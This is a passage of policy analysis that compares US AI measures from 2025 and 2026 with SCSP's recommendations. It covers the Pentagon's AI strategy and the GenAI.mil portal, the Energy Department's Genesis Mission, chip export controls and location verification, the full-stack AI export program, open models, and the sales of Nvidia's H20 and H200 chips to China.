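The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 named seven priority projects, which GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* lists under warfighting, intelligence and general administration. They include Agent Network, for AI agents that help manage battles, and Ender's Foundry, for AI-driven simulation. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to choose at least three follow-on projects of its own. The strategy also required updated catalogs of the department's data within 30 days, and included plans for more computing power and special pay for AI talent. It has the deadlines and central direction that SCSP had wanted, but applies them to many practical projects rather than to AGI.

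The most visible result is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models. It had 1.5 million users by June 2026, when Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described officials using it to write reports to lawmakers. By September, more than two million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, gave a figure for heavy users that suggests about a quarter of all users relied on it regularly. These figures show that people wanted the tool, but they don't measure whether it improved their work. Its use in reports to Congress is worrying because lawmakers rely on those reports to oversee the Pentagon and may not notice an invented detail.

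The portal also shows how much the Pentagon depends on private laboratories. It first offered Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two competitors in August 2026. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop one that performs badly.

By July 2026, a GenAI.mil Task Force was helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division streamline their workflows (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). This is close to what the July 2025 plan recommended, though helping units one at a time is slower than ranking workflows across the whole department. The Pentagon also made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

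Two developments that autumn sound more like SCSP's memo. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but said the mission was unchanged and existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The more substantial development is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it. A single command could give autonomous weapons the clear leadership that SCSP wanted for AGI, but its job would be to fight with those weapons rather than develop AGI.

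The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the federal program that most resembles a moonshot. On 13 November 2025 the department's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) announced that the department intended to form a consortium with private partners to curate scientific data from the national laboratories. Eleven days later Trump signed an executive order that launched the mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission connects the laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models to speed up scientific discovery.

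Genesis has the presidential backing and national scale that SCSP asked for. But it is one program rather than several competing ones, the Energy Department rather than a general runs it, and its goal is faster science. A model trained on the laboratories' data might be a step toward AGI, but Genesis could succeed completely without producing AGI.

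## Export controls and the sale of American AI abroad

SCSP wanted the United States to keep its most advanced AI technology away from China and to get allies to use as much of that technology as possible. Bajraktari does not attribute either idea to the submission and cites no document on chip controls. On selling AI abroad, SCSP's 2022 report *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* called for a "compelling tech package" to compete with China's.

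### Denying and spreading at once

Both aims depend on America's position in the chip industry. American and allied companies design the best AI chips and make most of the machines that produce them, which makes the United States what Bajraktari calls a "chokepoint power". A chip that goes to Japan isn't being used to train models in Shanghai. The Japanese buyer will also tend to stay with American software, because switching means rewriting code. The sale helps pay for the next generation of chips and leaves Chinese suppliers with one fewer customer.

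The aims conflict when a partner can't or won't keep the technology from China. A buyer in Malaysia might smuggle its chips to China or rent them to a Chinese company over the internet. Rules strict enough to prevent this also make American chips less attractive. The Biden administration tried to balance the two aims in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion rule, which capped exports of computing power to most countries and largely exempted 18 close allies. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that spring. China is the hardest case because it is both the main rival and potentially an enormous customer.

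Many other groups wanted both controls and promotion. The CNAS response, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri and Depp, 2025), recommended better controls on leading AI chips and a comprehensive strategy for promoting American AI around the world. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, similarly organized its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) around efforts to build trust in American AI and "deny advantages to adversaries".

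### Treating AGI like a weapon

In its January AGI memo, SCSP wanted counter-proliferation officials to cover AGI as well as weapons, and to apply the same methods to both. They would identify the chokepoints in building advanced systems, then use export controls, technology denial and international cooperation to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. SCSP also called for strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data.

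The comparison with weapons works fairly well for chips, which, like centrifuges for enriching uranium, are physical objects that few companies can make and inspectors can count. It works badly for software, which a thief can copy in minutes while the owner keeps the original. Training data is even harder to control because much of it comes from the public internet.

Controls on source code would also affect research inside the United States. Under American law, showing controlled source code to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens in California. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule could require them to get licenses for their own staff. That might be worth it for a few critical secrets, but SCSP didn't say which code it wanted to control.

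This proposal is *absent* from the July plan, which doesn't recommend controlling exports of source code or training data. The plan's new hardware controls cover chipmaking equipment rather than AGI designs. The counter-proliferation playbook is *partly adopted*, because the plan applies all three of the playbook's tools to chips but doesn't bring in the weapons officials or aim to contain AGI.

### Finding the chips

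The White House recommends exploring "location verification" to check that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, its greatest possible distance is

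300 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The division by two accounts for the message's trip out and back. Mainland China is farther from Singapore than that, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network also causes delay. A smuggler might also extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device that answers from Singapore. Even a perfect test wouldn't show who was using the chip.

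End-use monitoring addresses some of these gaps. An official visits the buyer to check that the chips are still there and are being used as described in the license application. The plan would have the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies to identify likely smuggling routes, then increase checks in high-risk countries, especially those where it has no export control officer. IAPS said the plan's measures to give Commerce better information were valuable. Visits can catch problems that a signal can't, but only if they are frequent enough to worry smugglers.

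The plan also calls for new controls on subsystems, the components of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restrict major machines, but not many of the parts inside them, so a Chinese company could buy the parts and try to build the machine itself. In the long run, these controls may matter more than those on chips, because they limit how many chips China can make, while a ban on foreign chips increases demand for Chinese ones.

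Bajraktari describes these measures as in line with SCSP's advice on preventing leaks of technology with military uses, but does not claim that SCSP invented them. The chip controls and tougher enforcement that SCSP supported count as *adopted*, though the plan includes only a promise to "explore" location verification.

### Bringing allies along

American controls achieve little if companies in other countries fill the orders that American companies must refuse. The plan calls this backfilling. The White House would first try to persuade allies to adopt the same controls, including through "plurilateral" agreements among a few countries, which don't have to wait for a large treaty body. If an ally backfills anyway, the plan suggests two forms of pressure.

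The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, can need an American license before it goes to China. The rule is powerful because nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, but each use of it gives foreign companies a reason to replace those tools. A secondary tariff is a tax on imports from a country because of its dealings with another country. If an ally's toolmakers kept supplying China, the United States could tax cars imported from that ally, which would hurt companies that had nothing to do with chips.

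SCSP's approach sounds more cooperative. Bajraktari mentions a "tiered-strategy for alliance cooperation" that would combine allies' strengths and deny rivals any advantage. The newsletter doesn't specify which countries belong in each tier or what they would receive. The Action Plan includes a strategy for an AI alliance, but it has no tiers and relies more on pressure, so SCSP's proposal is *partly adopted*.

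In the Atlantic Council's collected reactions, one contributor described the plan as "all sticks, few carrots" on international partnerships. That is a bit harsh, since the plan offers allies help with buying American AI, though the help is also meant to increase American sales. SCSP had long urged Washington to counter China in the bodies that set technical standards, and the plan adopted this recommendation. But another contributor, Trey Herr, noted that the State Department had just closed the office responsible for that work.

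### Selling the full stack

A full-stack export package combines chips, models, software, applications and standards in one offer. Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department, which selects the best. The State Department, the Export-Import Bank and other agencies then help arrange and finance deals that meet American security requirements. A country that wants a national AI system gets one contract instead of a dozen, and American suppliers can compete with subsidized Chinese offers. This is very close to what SCSP had wanted since 2022, so it counts as *adopted*.

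A program like this could become an obstacle if every foreign deal had to go through it. In *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF warned Commerce not to act as a gatekeeper, since Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were already closing full-stack deals abroad on their own. ITIF also advised Commerce to stress economic and security benefits rather than values. SCSP favors a "values-based coalition" in international forums, but ITIF is probably right about what persuades buyers, because a government choosing a supplier will consider price, performance and whether Washington might later cut off its chips.

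The program started slowly. Trump ordered it on the day of the plan's release, and the International Trade Administration (2025), which runs it within the Commerce Department, asked for public comment in October on how to choose the packages. Wilcox (2026) reports in *U.S. Launches Call For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* that the formal call for proposals came in March 2026. The security case for continuing the program is good. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* argues that strategically promoting American AI abroad can protect the homeland. A package with security conditions also gives Washington more say over the chips than an ordinary sale would.

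### Open models

The January memo and the plan differ most in tone on open models, which anyone can download and modify. SCSP worried that rival nations could easily weaponize them and asked the government for "a simple position" on mitigating the harm. It also wanted rules for protecting model weights that would balance open access with national security.

The White House supports open models because start-ups can build on them freely, researchers can study them, and companies can run them without sending sensitive data to a supplier. It also thinks they could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value". Its AI Action Plan would improve researchers' access to computing power and encourage small businesses to use open models, but let developers decide whether to release their models.

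The plan takes no position on mitigating the harm. It recommends testing whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, but doesn't say what should happen if an open model fails. This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a company can withdraw a closed model from sale but can't recall copies of an open one.

The best argument for the White House's position is that withholding American models wouldn't stop anyone from getting open models, because Chinese companies release good ones too. CNAS assumed these Chinese models were popular when it recommended a system for rapidly removing their censorship. A rival also needs chips to run a downloaded model at scale, so chip controls still limit what it can do, but they don't help much against a small group that needs to run a dangerous model only a few times.

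### Do chip controls backfire?

Critics say that controls push China to make its own chips and cost American companies a huge market. There is evidence for both. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the controls introduced in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA To Claw Back Lost China Market With H200 Approval* says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero.

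But selling chips wouldn't necessarily stop the drive. Rhodium itself doubts that Washington can keep China dependent on American AI technology, because Beijing is determined to become self-reliant. China could buy American chips while its own were inferior, use them to train better models, and drop them once its own had caught up.

The lost sales are also smaller than they look if chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell other buyers the chips it can't sell to China. *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (Caixin Global, May 2026) reported record revenue of $81.6 billion for the company, none of it from H200 sales in China. The objection about lost sales would be stronger if demand elsewhere fell.

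Analysts disagree about how much denying China chips achieves. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls chip controls the only American policy capable of slowing China's AI progress, and notes that both China's premier and the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, have named them as the biggest constraint. Hsu, in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, thinks that denying individual chips matters less than it once did, and that data centers, power and speed of deployment matter more. But China is strong on power and construction, so Hsu's argument could equally be a reason to hold on to the American advantage in chips, the one advantage China can't quickly match.

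### Nvidia's chips and China

In July 2025, days before releasing the AI Action Plan, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip less powerful than Nvidia's best. The decision departed from the language of the plan, which called denying adversaries advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* agreed with that statement and objected to the H20 decision. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in restricting chip sales to China as well as a security argument for doing so.

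In August, Fortune (2025) reported that the US government expected 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China but had published no regulation requiring the payment. In December, Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 to China in return for a 25% share, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). At about the same time, the Justice Department announced arrests over the smuggling of H100s and H200s to China and described the chips as "integral to modern military applications". The Washington Times (2025) covered both the approval and the arrests.

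CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains how the government turned the deal into law. On 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule permitting the sales, and the next day Trump put a 25% import tariff on H200s and a comparable AMD chip. The chips come from Taiwan and pass through the United States for testing, so the import tariff works as an export fee. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxed the chips as imports. The fee raises money but doesn't reduce the danger of the Chinese military using the chips.

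Beijing was also an obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-control risks in the H20, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), and customs officers reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter. Beijing's concern about tracking is a problem for location verification, which is likely to alarm Chinese officials even if it reassures Washington. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes a more selective policy, under which a few important AI developers could buy H200s while the government kept pushing for self-sufficiency.

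A Commerce official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The same official confirmed that smuggling was going on, as Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* reported. By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) found that none of the chips had shipped. Mujtaba gives a limit of 75,000 chips per company. Each H200 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so the full allowance would come to

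10 × 75,000 × 0.7 kW = 525,000 kW, or 525 megawatts

That is about half of a one-gigawatt cluster, not counting the power used for cooling. If the sales went ahead in full, they would add substantially to China's computing power.

SCSP seems to have made no public comment on the H20 or H200 sales. Bajraktari's newsletter praised the plan's chip controls without mentioning the H20 decision. That decision conflicts with SCSP's stated aim of keeping rivals from "any technology advantage".

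### Chinese companies using chips abroad

As the administration opened direct sales, it also tightened the rules on chips outside China. On 31 May 2026, Commerce said that license requirements from 2023 also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. According to TelecomLive's *In an unusual weekend announcement, US tells companies to stop passage*, hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's most powerful chips may already have reached Chinese companies through offices in countries such as Malaysia.

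Renting was a bigger gap, because a Chinese laboratory could train a model on chips in another country without owning or importing any. Location verification would not detect this, since the chips would be where they were supposed to be. The July plan has no recommendation on renting. In January 2026, the month the H200 rule appeared, IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing interest in Congress in restricting such remote access, and described that interest and the rule as sending mixed signals. A law on remote access would be harder to trade away than a Commerce Department rule, which the administration can rewrite after a meeting with Xi Jinping.
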